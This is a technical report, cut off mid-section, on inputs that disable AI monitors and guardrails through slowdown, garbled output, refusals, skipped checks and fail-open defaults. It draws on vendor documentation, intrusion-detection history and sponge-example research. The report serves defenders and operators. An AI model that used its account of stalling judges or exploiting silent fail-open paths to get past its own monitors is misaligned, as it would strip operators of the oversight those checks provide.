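# Adversarial inputs that disable AI monitors instead of fooling them

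## What it means to disable a monitor

An AI monitor is an automated check on what an AI system receives, writes or does. It may scan a question before it reaches a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, or a command that an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) is about to run. Operators use monitors because AI systems now produce far more than people can read. They need a monitor to return a verdict, which is a decision, such as allow or block, that other software can act on.

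An attacker can defeat a monitor by misleading it into passing a harmful action as harmless, or by stopping it from giving any usable verdict. *Sponge Examples*, by Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, noted that researchers had a large taxonomy of attacks on the confidentiality and integrity of machine learning, and asked, "What about availability?" Availability matters more for a monitor than for most software, since disabling a monitor may also remove the protection it provides.

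### Where monitors sit

Some monitors check actions before they happen. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people kept clicking but stopped paying close attention to what they approved. In March 2026, the company introduced auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier now reviews each tool call before it runs and checks for destructive steps such as mass file deletion. Safe actions go ahead, while risky ones are blocked and Claude tries another approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode would become the default on most plans, and an October update extended this to new sessions in most Claude apps.

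InfoQ (2026) quoted one company's head of product on the appeal: "You can now run Claude and actually walk away." That convenience also makes a failed check more serious, because there may be nobody at the keyboard when it fails. InfoQ also reports that auto mode inspects file contents, command results and web pages before they reach the agent, and adds a warning where the content seems malicious.

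A guardrail is a monitor that makes a request or action wait for its verdict. Other monitors run alongside the system and receive a copy of its activity. They can raise an alarm or halt the agent, but no step waits for their verdict.

Still other monitors read logs afterwards, which is how OpenAI checks its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that over five months the company had monitored tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what an agent did in a task. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal testing, and no real conversation reached the highest level. OpenAI aimed to eventually check actions before they happen, but this depended on making the monitor faster.

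One product can combine these positions. According to BestHub's *Claude Code Auto Mode Eliminates Manual Approvals*, a third-party summary and so a weaker source, Claude Code checks the task description before it launches a helper agent, every tool call during the agent's run, and the whole history at the end.

A monitor's position determines what an attacker gains by disabling it. A disabled guardrail either holds up the work or lets it through unchecked. If the monitor runs alongside the work, disabling it gives the attacker time to act before anyone responds. A log monitor could not have prevented the action, so the operator loses the chance to find out about it.

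### How a monitor reaches a verdict

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often fragments of words. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of the sixteen-letter word "Athazagoraphobia", which GPT-2 reads as four tokens when it is spelled correctly and seven when it contains a single typing error. The work a model does to process a text therefore depends on more than the number of letters.

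A classifier, in the sense used here, runs the input's tokens through a fixed series of arithmetic steps and returns a label or score, such as 0.93 for "harmful". The operator sets a threshold, and any input that scores above it is blocked. The amount of computation depends roughly on the input's length, and the content of the text has little influence on how long the classifier runs. A classifier can still fail to answer, for instance when the input exceeds its maximum length or the server is down.

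A reasoning judge is a language model that writes out an analysis before its verdict. The operator gives it instructions along with the material to judge. The model generates its output one token at a time, computing each from the text so far, until it produces a stop marker or reaches a limit. An ordinary program then searches the output for the verdict. This arrangement suits questions that depend on context. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the monitor in auto mode, which reviews the conversation and decides whether an action matches what the user asked for. Anthropic's documentation calls this monitor a classifier, but Willison notes that it appears to run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, so a product's name does not reliably indicate how a monitor computes its answer.

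A reasoning judge is flexible, but it produces a verdict only if its analysis ends in time, it carries out the task at all, and its output has the form that the program expects. Shumailov and colleagues describe token-by-token writing as adding "an unbounded loop" to the computation. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), identifies a further weakness of language models in general, which is that they receive data and instructions through the same channel. The attacker's text can therefore affect how a judge behaves as well as what it concludes.

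### Fooling and disabling

Computer security has long distinguished the integrity of a system from its availability, and NIST applies both terms to AI. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker. An availability breakdown disrupts other users' or processes' timely and reliable access to the system.

In this report, fooling a monitor, also called evasion, means making a working monitor give the wrong verdict. Disabling it means making it give no verdict, or one that no longer depends on what it is judging.

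The last part of that definition goes beyond NIST's idea of availability. If an input makes a monitor answer "allow" to everything, the answers still arrive on time and in the right format, so under NIST's wording this could count as an integrity problem. But the operator learns as little from these answers as from a server that is down. Approval fatigue is the human equivalent. A person who clicks "approve" whatever the screen shows still returns a decision, but it shouldn't count as a review. An operator can test for this by changing the material from harmless to harmful and checking whether the answer changes. A monitor is disabled if it gives the same answer in every case, whereas one that misjudges a disguised command but still blocks the same command without its disguise has been fooled.

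The two problems also need different fixes. Better training data may help a monitor learn to recognise a disguise, but it doesn't help a monitor that runs out of time before it reaches a conclusion.

A missing verdict is any outcome without a usable decision: an error, a timeout, a cut-off output, an output that the program cannot read, a refusal, or a check that never ran. The fallback is whatever then decides in the monitor's place. It may be a second monitor, a person, or old code written for a different purpose. A failure is silent when the rest of the system treats it as a normal result. For example, a program that searches for the word "block" and allows everything else will treat an empty output as approval.

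A system is fail-open if the action goes ahead when the monitor's verdict is missing, and fail-closed if the action stops. The security organisation MITRE lists failing open as a software weakness. *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* defines it as falling back, after an error, to a state less secure than other available options. The comparison with other options matters because failing closed also has risks. An attacker who can trigger missing verdicts in a fail-closed system can halt legitimate work.

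### A worked example

In a hypothetical service, agents perform 100,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful. The service's monitor catches 95% of harmful actions when it works. Even without an attacker, it gives no verdict on 0.2% of the harmless actions, or about 200 a day.

With the monitor working, the service catches on average

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 harmful actions a day.

Now suppose that an attacker can disable the monitor on six of the ten, and that the service is fail-open. Those six go ahead. The monitor judges the other four as well as ever, and the service catches

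4 × 0.95 = 3.8.

The monitor gave no verdict on six of the ten harmful actions, so they don't count as errors if the operator measures accuracy only over the harmful actions that received a verdict. Measured that way, accuracy is still 95%. To do the same damage by fooling alone, the attacker would have to lower the catch rate across all ten actions to 38%, which an accuracy test on those inputs would show.

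More generally, if *d* is the share of harmful actions on which the attacker can disable the monitor, a fail-open service catches 10 × 0.95 × (1 − *d*) of them. A more accurate monitor barely helps once *d* is large. At *d* = 0.6, raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% increases the number caught from 3.8 to 3.96, while keeping the rate at 95% and halving *d* to 0.3 increases it to 6.65.

### What intrusion detection already taught

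Network engineers met this problem in the 1990s. A network intrusion detection system reads copies of the traffic on a network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Paxson (1997), in *Attacks on the monitor*, sorted attacks on such systems, including his own detector, Bro, into overload, crash and subterfuge. Overload and crash attacks disable the detector, while subterfuge attacks fool it about what the traffic means.

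Both forms of disabling have two phases. In Paxson's *Overload attacks* (1997), the attacker first overloads the detector until it can't keep up, then attempts a break-in it would otherwise have caught. The attacker can't be sure the detector is busy enough to miss the break-in, so Paxson advised operators to leave some doubt about its capacity. He also considered letting an overburdened detector skip part of the traffic, but noted that an attacker who knows which part it skips will use that part.

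For crashes, Paxson's *Crash attacks* (1997) describes a timer that checks at intervals whether Bro is still stuck on the same packet (a small unit of network data). If it is, the timer's handler logs this and shuts Bro down. The script that launched Bro detects the exit and starts a simple recording program as a fallback, in the sense defined above. The break-in then escapes detection in real time, but the operator has a record of it, except for a short gap while the recorder starts.

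Paxson saw one advantage for the defender in overload and crash attacks, which is that they leave traces. A successful subterfuge attack leaves none, as Paxson's *Subterfuge attacks* (1997) points out. The traces help only if somebody looks at them, so Bro reported its own count of dropped packets.

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) distinguishes attacks on a detector's accuracy from attacks on its availability, and connects the latter to failing open. A good firewall is fail-closed, meaning that it cuts off the network if it crashes. An intrusion detection system (IDS) that only reads copies of the traffic can't do this, so it is fail-open by design. An attacker who can crash it or exhaust its resources can proceed "as if the IDS wasn't even there".

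Ptacek and Newsham also explained why the detector is likely to fail before the machines it protects. Each machine handles only its own traffic, while the detector has to follow the traffic of all of them and work out how each will respond. An attacker can exhaust the detector's processor, memory, disk space or network connection. They tested four commercial products, but only with attacks that fool the detector, so their case on denial of service, the general name for attacks on availability, rested on argument.

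The measurements came from *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003), which exploited the gap between the usual and worst running times of a common data structure, the hash table. A hash table uses a formula to sort items into numbered buckets, and a program can find an item quickly because each bucket usually holds only a few. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program has to search through all the earlier items each time it adds another. Adding *n* items then takes roughly *n*²/2 steps instead of about *n*. For 65,536 items, that is about two billion steps.

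Crosby and Wallach computed packets that would all land in one of Bro's buckets. Bro normally processed about 1,200 packets a second on their test machine, but with these packets it processed only 24. When they sent the packets to a running detector at 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, Bro dropped 31% of its traffic. Repeating the packets in a more damaging order raised the loss to 71%, and ten times the bandwidth raised it only to 78%. Random packets could also overwhelm Bro, but only at about 400 kilobits a second, some 25 times the bandwidth the chosen packets needed.

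Bro lost traffic in bursts. Each time it fell behind, the operating system's buffer filled up, and almost all new traffic went unread until Bro had cleared its backlog. The experimenters simplified the set-up by having Bro track only one type of suspicious activity and by shortening one of its timeouts to speed up the tests. They showed that Bro lost most of its traffic and inferred that an intruder could have used the gap, but they did not stage a break-in.

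They saw two remedies. A program can use algorithms with no worst case that an attacker can predict, or it can detect that it is in its worst case and respond. The first was easy for hash tables, because a program can choose its bucket formula at random when it starts, so nobody can prepare the packets in advance. A reasoning judge has no obvious equivalent, since the length of its analysis depends on the text it is given. That leaves the second remedy, which requires deciding how the judge should respond when it detects its worst case.

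An attacker can disable today's monitors in three ways. The first is to slow the monitor until its verdict comes too late or not at all. Sponge examples, which are inputs built to make a model use as much time or energy as possible, work this way, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks on language models. The second is to destroy the monitor's judgement, so that it keeps running but outputs nonsense or gives the same answer whatever it reads. The third is to cause a refusal, in which a judge built on a safety-trained model declines to analyse the material and returns a polite message with no decision in it. Malware has already tried to exploit this. Overload is an old problem for detectors, but refusal is a newer one, since earlier network monitors such as Bro had no way to decline a packet.

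## Tracing what happens when no verdict arrives

Suppose an agent in the hypothetical service above proposes to upload a customer file to an outside address. Before the upload starts, a routing rule decides whether this kind of action needs a check. If it does, the calling program, the code that asks for a verdict and acts on it, collects the material to judge, sends it to the monitor and starts a timer. The monitor computes a reply, and a parser searches it for the verdict. A final rule uses the verdict to allow or block the upload, and a log records what happened.

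The verdict can go missing at any of these points. The routing rule may send the upload past the monitor, or the file may be too long for the monitor to read. The monitor's server may return an error or fail to reply before the timer runs out. A reply that does arrive may be cut off at a length limit, unreadable to the parser, or a refusal. In each case, the upload may go ahead even though no monitor has found it harmless, because each piece of software reacts only to what it receives from the one before.

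### How an empty reply becomes an approval

The following program, in pseudocode, blocks an action only when it finds the word "unsafe" in the monitor's reply.

```
function may_run(action):
    reply = ""
    try:
        reply = ask_monitor(action, time_limit = 5 seconds)
    on error:
        log("monitor error")
    if reply contains "unsafe":
        log("blocked")
        return NO
    log("approved")
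    return YES
```

A program that blocks an upload only when the monitor's reply contains "unsafe" works in a demonstration, where the monitor answers "safe" or "unsafe" every time. If the monitor's server is down, the error handler logs the error and the program continues with an empty reply. That reply doesn't contain "unsafe", so the program approves the upload. The programmer probably added the error handler to keep the service from crashing, and may never have decided that unchecked uploads should go ahead.

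The table shows how this program handles each kind of missing verdict. Web services return a numeric status code, where 200 means success and codes from 500 upwards mean a server fault.

| How the verdict goes missing | What the program receives | What the program does | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service error | A code such as 500, or no connection | Approves | "monitor error", then "approved" |
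| Timeout | Nothing within five seconds | Approves | "monitor error", then "approved" |
| Output cut at a length limit | Code 200 with part of an analysis, or no text | Approves, unless the fragment contains "unsafe" | Usually "approved" |
| Unreadable output | Code 200 with a complete text in the wrong form, such as "verdict: harmful" | Approves, unless the text contains "unsafe" | Usually "approved" |
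| Refusal | Code 200 with a polite message | Approves, unless the message contains "unsafe" | Usually "approved" |
| Input too long to check | An error, or a verdict on a shortened input | Approves after an error; otherwise follows the verdict on the part that the monitor read | "monitor error", then "approved"; or a normal entry |
| Check never called | Nothing, because it sent no request | Does not run, so the action goes ahead | No entry |

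The word search can also wrongly block an action, for example if the monitor replies "This is not unsafe", or if its analysis was cut off after opening with the question of whether the upload was unsafe. The outcome then depends on incidental wording, which an attacker may be able to influence.

On an ordinary day, the monitor in the hypothetical service gives no verdict on about 200 harmless actions. If its replies in most of these cases are cut off or unreadable, this log lists them as ordinary approvals, and nobody reading it could tell that the monitor had failed.

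A safer program returns one of three values: allow, block or missing.

```
function check(action):
    try:
        reply = ask_monitor(action, time_limit = 5 seconds)
    on error e:
        return MISSING, e.kind
    if reply.stop_reason is not "finished":
        return MISSING, reply.stop_reason
    if reply.verdict is exactly "allow":
        return ALLOW
    if reply.verdict is exactly "block":
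        return BLOCK
    return MISSING, "unreadable"
```

An upload now counts as allowed only if the monitor finished its reply and put the expected word in the expected place. An empty reply, a refusal or an unforeseen failure reaches the last line and becomes MISSING. The calling program needs a third branch, the fallback, to handle that value. Someone must now decide separately whether the fallback blocks or allows the upload. The log can record the reason for each missing verdict.

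Two cases in the table can still get past this function. A monitor that silently shortens a long input returns a normal-looking "allow", so the program also needs to compare the length it sent with the length the monitor read. The function also can't return MISSING if nothing calls it. One solution is to have the upload code check for an ALLOW recorded for that upload and treat the absence of any record as a missing verdict.

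OpenAI's programming agent Codex also distinguishes a timeout from a denial. Codex runs inside a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews its requests to go beyond those limits. After a denial, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. If the review times out, Codex receives a separate timeout result, with a note that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

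The difference also matters for a circuit breaker that interrupts Codex after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. The documentation doesn't specify whether a timeout counts as such a result. If it does, an input that occasionally stalls the reviewer could keep that count from reaching three, though denials would still add up toward the limit of ten.

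A third value helps only if the calling program reads it. In a guardrails library from the software security company Mend, a check that fails to run sets a field called `execution_failed` but leaves the field that reports violations false, and by default the request continues. An application that reads only the violations field has the same fault as the word search.

### Where verdicts go missing in practice

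Real monitors produce every kind of missing verdict in the table. For Claude Code's auto mode alone, Anthropic lists separate error messages for an action the classifier could not evaluate, a transcript that exceeded its context window (the most text a model can take in at once), a request that a safety safeguard refused, and a server check that gave no verdict. Anthropic's English error reference also lists a message for a model that is temporarily unavailable.

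Some models write hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and both count toward the same token limit, so long reasoning can leave the reply empty. A developer's forum post, *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, describes a chat application that received no text in reply to a prompt that needed complex reasoning. The stalled responses had always used exactly 2,048 tokens, which turned out to be a default limit. A reasoning judge that runs on such a model could fail in the same way, most likely on material that takes a lot of analysis.

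Operators can also cause unreadable output. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a gateway, software that sits between applications and the models they use, with language models as its guardrails. The gateway adds an instruction to reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with a true-or-false field for violations. It can still read the JSON when there is other text around it. But if an operator's own prompt also asks for "YES or NO", the two instructions conflict and the parser fails.

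On the same gateway, a check can run without covering the action. The guardrails receive only the text of the latest user message or of the model's answer, not earlier messages, images or the contents of tool calls. Databricks says this keeps the guardrail's input short and fast to process. If the upload in the example above were a tool call, the guardrail might approve the accompanying text without reading the upload, and the log would then show a pass even though the upload itself had no verdict.

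Some inputs are too large for a monitor to check. Model Armor, Google's filter for prompts and responses, accepts documents of up to 4 megabytes from the open-source gateway LiteLLM. LiteLLM blocks larger documents if it is set to stop on errors. A separate setting lets attachments through unscanned if they contain nothing LiteLLM could send to the filter, but this doesn't apply to oversized documents.

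A check that never runs is the hardest case to find in a log. LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* states that guardrails are off for pass-through endpoints, one of the routes by which requests can travel through the gateway, unless the operator turns them on. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* documents several such gaps in another gateway, AISIX:

- No guardrail screens files that users upload or download, even if it would block the same text in a chat message. The usage record for a file request has empty guardrail fields and no warning.
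- A guardrail for one model doesn't run when a request goes to a group that contains the model.
- If somebody deletes a guardrail's last attachment, meaning the setting that ties it to a model, team or user key, the guardrail still exists but inspects nothing. The dashboard labels it "Not attached".

### What products do by default

When a check fails, the product's default settings usually determine what happens next, and vendors have chosen opposite defaults. Vendors also change their defaults, and much of their documentation is undated, so this section gives version numbers and dates where they are available.

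Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* covers the filter on the models, including OpenAI's, that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without it, and the application receives the generated text with the ordinary success code, 200. The only sign that the filter didn't run is an error object inside the response, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for. When the filter catches a harmful prompt, the whole call fails with code 400, so developers will notice a blocked prompt but can easily overlook a missed check.

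OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes a default that leaves even less evidence. If a guardrail fails to run, the library reports `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value it reports when a check runs and finds no violation. The documentation gives an invalid model name as an example, so a typo in a configuration file could disable a guardrail on every request. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", though the usual security term is fail-open. The strict alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error that the application has to handle.

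Google uses both defaults for the same filter, Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. It still reports configuration errors, such as missing permissions or an exhausted quota, when the filter is set to block. According to Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, a page updated on 18 June 2026, another product rejects the request if Model Armor fails to process it and the operator hasn't chosen a failure mode. The effect of a missing verdict therefore depends on the calling program and can't be predicted just from knowing which monitor a system uses.

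According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode denies an action if the server's review gives no verdict, for instance because the response ended early or the results were unreadable. If the server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code instead falls back to another monitor, a classifier that it calls through its own requests.

Hooks are checks that users write themselves and attach to events such as a tool call. By contrast, when a hook crashes, times out or can't start, the action usually goes ahead, subject to any other permission checks, according to Anthropic. A script signals its result to Claude Code with a number called an exit code. It can block the action by exiting with 2, or by exiting with 0, the code for success, and printing a decision to deny. Exiting with 1, which conventionally means failure on Unix systems, doesn't block the action by itself. If a user mistypes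 the path to a security script, the check never runs and the user sees only an error notice in the transcript. Since version 2.1.295, users can make the common types of hook block the action when they fail by setting `onFailure` to "block". The documentation suggests testing this setting by leaving the script out and asking Claude to run a harmless command, which should then be blocked.

Other products fail closed by default. The Databricks gateway blocks a request if a guardrail call fails, times out or returns an unreadable response. It allows two attempts of 15 seconds each, so a request may wait 30 seconds before it fails. It returns different error codes for timeouts and detected violations, so the application can tell when a verdict is missing. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers a gateway policy that calls Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. By default,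 the policy waits up to five seconds and rejects the request with code 503 if the call fails, but operators can switch it to fail-open. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* integration also returns an error when its guardrail is unreachable, unless the operator chooses otherwise.

Before version 0.11.0, the AISIX gateway let requests through unscanned when an external guardrail was unreachable. It now blocks them unless the operator has set `fail_open` to true. The change made many configurations stricter, but API7 warns that some become more permissive. `fail_open` used to have no effect on guardrails that match keywords or personal data. If an operator had set it to true on one of those guardrails, the upgraded gateway will now let through requests that it can't read.

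One chain of software can also respond differently to different failures. Fiddler, a company that sells AI monitoring tools, documents two settings for its guardrail in the LiteLLM gateway. If Fiddler's service is unreachable, the gateway blocks the request by default. If the service is running but one of its detectors fails or times out, and the operator hasn't set a failure mode, the request goes through. An operator who tests the system by disconnecting the service would see it block and might conclude that it always fails closed, even though an input that stalls a detector would still get through. Fiddler adds that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept a setting called `fail_on_error` without an error but ignore it.

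Some systems don't wait for a verdict even when everything works. Amazon Bedrock can send a model's answer to the user in pieces while the guardrail scans it in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that users may see inappropriate content until the scan finishes and the guardrail blocks the remaining pieces. An input that delays the scan therefore gives the user time to read more of the answer.

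### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

In a large outage at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, one fault produced both a missing verdict and a meaningless one. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that no attack or other malicious activity had caused the outage, directly or indirectly.

Cloudflare runs a machine learning model that gives every request a bot score, which website owners use to decide which automated visitors to admit. The model bases its score on traits of the request, called features, which are listed in a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes. That morning, a change to database permissions caused the query that generates the file to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200, but the duplicates pushed the new file past that limit.

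Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its proxy, the software that handles their traffic, and the versions failed differently. The newer version didn't handle the error, so it crashed and returned server errors to visitors. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Website owners who used the scores to block bots then blocked many legitimate visitors, while owners who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

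By the definition used here, both versions had a disabled monitor. But the three-valued function above would have caught only the first failure, because the older version still returned a readable score of zero. To catch the second, an operator would have to notice that the score no longer varied with the request. If the older version had instead given every request a score that meant "human", the same fault would have admitted every bot without any error.

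Other Cloudflare products failed in different ways. Most users couldn't log in through Access, the company's authentication service, and those whose logins failed couldn't reach the applications behind it. The email security product kept delivering mail, but it lost one of its sources of information about senders and detected spam less accurately.

The cause was hard to find because the network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database had received the permissions change, so each new file could be good or bad. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and some engineers suspected an attack. The company's debugging systems added information to each unhandled error and used so much processor time that responses slowed.

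At 13:05 UTC, engineers moved Access and another affected service to the older proxy, where the fault did less damage. They restored most traffic by 14:30, about three hours after the outage began, and all systems by 17:06. Cloudflare then planned to validate its own configuration files as strictly as it validates files from users and to review how each part of the proxy behaves after an error.

### Missing verdicts in model evaluations

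Developers also use reasoning judges to evaluate models, for example by having a judge read 1,000 transcripts of an agent's work and count the harmful ones. The evaluation program has to parse the judge's output, as a guardrail's calling program does. If it can't parse an output, it may drop the transcript or count it as a pass, and either choice can make the agent look safer than it is.

Suppose that the hypothetical service tests its agents this way, and that 100 of the 1,000 transcripts are in fact harmful. The judge gives no usable verdict on 40 of these, perhaps because their content makes it refuse. It catches 95% of the other 60, which is 57. Among the 900 harmless transcripts it raises no false alarms, and it fails to give a verdict on two. The reported rate of harmful behaviour then depends on what the program does with the 42 missing verdicts:

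- if it drops them, 57 / 958 = 5.9%;
- if it counts them as passes, 57 / 1,000 = 5.7%;
- if it counts them as harmful, 99 / 1,000 = 9.9%.

The true rate is 10%. Dropping the unreadable outputs distorts the estimate unless the judge fails equally often on harmful and harmless transcripts. Here it fails on 40% of the harmful ones and 0.2% of the rest. Counting every missing verdict as harmful comes close to the true rate here, but would exaggerate it if most of the failures were on harmless transcripts. An evaluator who doesn't know why the verdicts are missing can report how many are missing and give the range from 5.7% to 9.9%.

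An evaluation of the monitor itself can make the opposite mistake. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* explains that Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, looks for particular markers in the response to tell whether Google's filter has blocked something. But Google's platform can skip the filter and continue, so a response without a marker may mean that the filter approved the text or that it never ran. A test that counts every unmarked response to a harmful prompt as a wrong verdict would mistake an outage for poor accuracy, and the developer might try to retrain a filter that needed a more reliable connection.

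Trial modes, in which a guardrail checks live traffic but blocks nothing, raise the same difficulty. Operators use them to see how often a new guardrail would intervene. In the Databricks gateway, a guardrail that fails or times out in this mode silently lets the request through. Operators can find these failures by turning on a separate log of the guardrail's calls, which records each call's status code and raw reply. AISIX records a failed check in trial mode as one that would have blocked the request, which can make an unreliable guardrail look strict. API7's metrics label each failure with its cause, and operators have to filter by that label to separate outages from violations.

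## Estimating how far an input can slow a monitor

A guardrail with a five-second time limit gives no verdict on an input that takes it six seconds to process. An operator therefore needs to estimate how long a single input could keep the monitor running. Most of a language model's running time goes to generating output, so an input can slow a reasoning judge, which writes out its reasoning, far more than it can slow a classifier.

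### What one call costs

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model's work on a request into two stages. The model first reads the whole input in one pass, which takes time roughly in proportion to the input's length. It then writes its output one token at a time, with another full pass for each token. The hardware can process all the input tokens at once, but it must finish each output token before starting the next.

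As a rough estimate,

time ≈ *a* × input tokens + *b* × output tokens,

where *a* is the time to read one token and *b* is the time to write one. Both depend on the model, the hardware and the load, and *b* is usually much larger. The output lengths and running times that Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Chatter Attack* imply a *b* of roughly 5 to 25 milliseconds for three open models. The examples below assume 20 milliseconds for *b* and 0.2 milliseconds for *a*.

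Suppose that a monitor in the hypothetical service has to judge an action whose record is 2,000 tokens long. A classifier that produces a single token needs

0.2 × 2,000 + 20 × 1 = 420 milliseconds.

A reasoning judge that writes its usual 300 tokens needs

0.2 × 2,000 + 20 × 300 = 6,400 milliseconds, or 6.4 seconds.

If the operator lets the judge write up to 8,000 tokens, and an input makes it use them all, the same call takes

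0.2 × 2,000 + 20 × 8,000 = 160,400 milliseconds, or 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

The attacker has made the judge 25 times slower without lengthening the input. The attacker can slow the classifier only by sending more text. By the formula, the classifier would take about four seconds to process an input ten times as long.

The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the formula underestimates the time that long inputs take. Language models use attention, which in its standard form compares each token with every token before it. An input of 2,000 tokens requires about 2 million comparisons, while one of 20,000 tokens requires about 200 million. These comparisons take little of the total time for short inputs, but their number grows with the square of the input length, so they eventually take most of it. An operator can add a third term, *c* × (input tokens)², or measure *a* at the longest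 input that the monitor accepts. Attention also makes *b* rise slowly during a long output, because the model compares each new token with all the text so far.

### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples in 2020, when they asked whether a model could need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. Engineers tune hardware and software for typical inputs, so an attacker who searches for the worst input can remove much of the benefit. The researchers called the difference between the average and worst cases the energy gap.

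Much of the gap comes from how software splits text into tokens. The program that does this, a tokeniser, has a limited list of common words and fragments, so it has to build a rare or misspelt word, such as "Athazagoraphobia" above, from several pieces. Fifty characters of strange text can therefore become many more tokens than fifty characters of plain English. The output may also grow, which adds further computation. A smaller part of the gap comes from hardware that saves work by skipping multiplications by zero. Some inputs produce fewer zeros inside the model, so the hardware can skip fewer multiplications.

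Shumailov and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of access. The first knows the model's internal details. The second can only send it inputs and measure how much time or energy it uses. The third, called "blind", has neither kind of access and has to reuse inputs found on another model. For the first two, an automated search varied a pool of inputs and kept the ones that took the most time or energy.

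The researchers tested translators, text classifiers and image classifiers, none of them deployed as a monitor. With full knowledge of two English-to-German translators, they found inputs that took about 24 and 26 times as long to process as natural text of the same size and used about 28 and 31 times as much energy. The slowdown for an English-to-French translator was only about fourfold.

The text classifiers are more like the monitors in this report, and their results varied even more. On two tasks, the longest sponge examples took about 1.3 times as long as natural text. On a third task, working out what a pronoun refers to, they took almost 21 times as long, and even random text took ten times as long. So a classifier's running time can vary widely even if it outputs only a short label. Image classifiers, which usually resize every picture to fixed dimensions, used only 1% to 3% more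 energy.

Sponge examples lost most of their effect when the researchers ran them on a different model. Inputs that slowed one translation model by a factor of about 43 on a graphics processor (GPU) slowed three others by factors of 1.6 to 3.3. An attacker who cannot measure the target could still slow it, but much less than one who can.

The researchers also tested Microsoft's live Azure translation service without knowing its design. They limited inputs to 50 characters, although the service accepted 10,000, and sent them one at a time. Natural text took about 1 millisecond on average, while the worst inputs took up to 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. The very fast baseline inflates this ratio, so the six-second figure is more useful to an operator choosing a time limit. The worst inputs produced translations thousands of characters long, and the service gave them confidence scores above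 0.9, so checking for low confidence would not have caught them. Four separate runs all found very slow inputs. The experiments took about 200,000 queries in all, and the researchers reported the weakness to Microsoft.

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a cut-off as a defence. Before deployment, the operator measures how much time or energy natural inputs need and sets a threshold. The system then stops any call that exceeds it, so a sponge example produces only an error message. They noted that limiting the number of requests doesn't solve the problem, because each request can use so much more time or energy than a natural input.

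A cut-off works well against an attacker who wants to drain a battery or run up a bill. But a monitor that is cut off returns an error message instead of a verdict, so the attacker may still succeed. The researchers noted the same problem in self-driving cars, where a jammed vision system needs a fallback such as slowing to a stop and alerting the driver.

### Later attacks and how researchers measure them

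The March 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts later attacks on language models by the behaviour they produce. In overthinking, the model stays on task and eventually stops normally, but writes much more than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the task no longer controls the output, and the model may repeat itself or fall into a loop. Length alone doesn't separate the two, since one long output can begin as overthinking and end as drift.

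A monitor can exceed its time limit by overthinking or by drifting, but an operator would see different output in each case. Overthinking produces a plausible analysis that arrives late, while drifting produces visibly broken text.

Researchers use several measures of slowdown that are hard to compare. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines the over-generation factor and the stall rate to put different attacks on a common scale.

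| Measure | Definition | Weakness for judging a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Output tokens or time under attack, divided by the ordinary figure | Looks large if ordinary outputs are very short |
| Over-generation factor | Output tokens divided by the size of the model's context window | Looks small if the window is large, even when the call takes minutes |
| Stall rate | Share of calls that reach the output limit without a stop marker | Ignores long outputs that do end, and depends on the limit |
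| Time to first token | Time from the request to the first output token | Leaves out nearly all the writing |
| Tokens per second | Speed of writing | Leaves out how much the model writes |

These measures can diverge widely. In Manu and colleagues' tests, the small model Phi-3 wrote an average of 11,061 tokens under attack. Its context window holds 4,096 tokens, so its over-generation factor was 2.7. The same output from a judge with a 200,000-token window would have a factor of only 0.06, but at 20 milliseconds a token it would still take more than three and a half minutes. A monitor's operator mostly needs to know how often a call exceeds the time limit, which none of the five measures gives directly.

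### Output that does not end

At each step of its writing, a model gives the stop marker some probability, and some attacks work by keeping that probability low.

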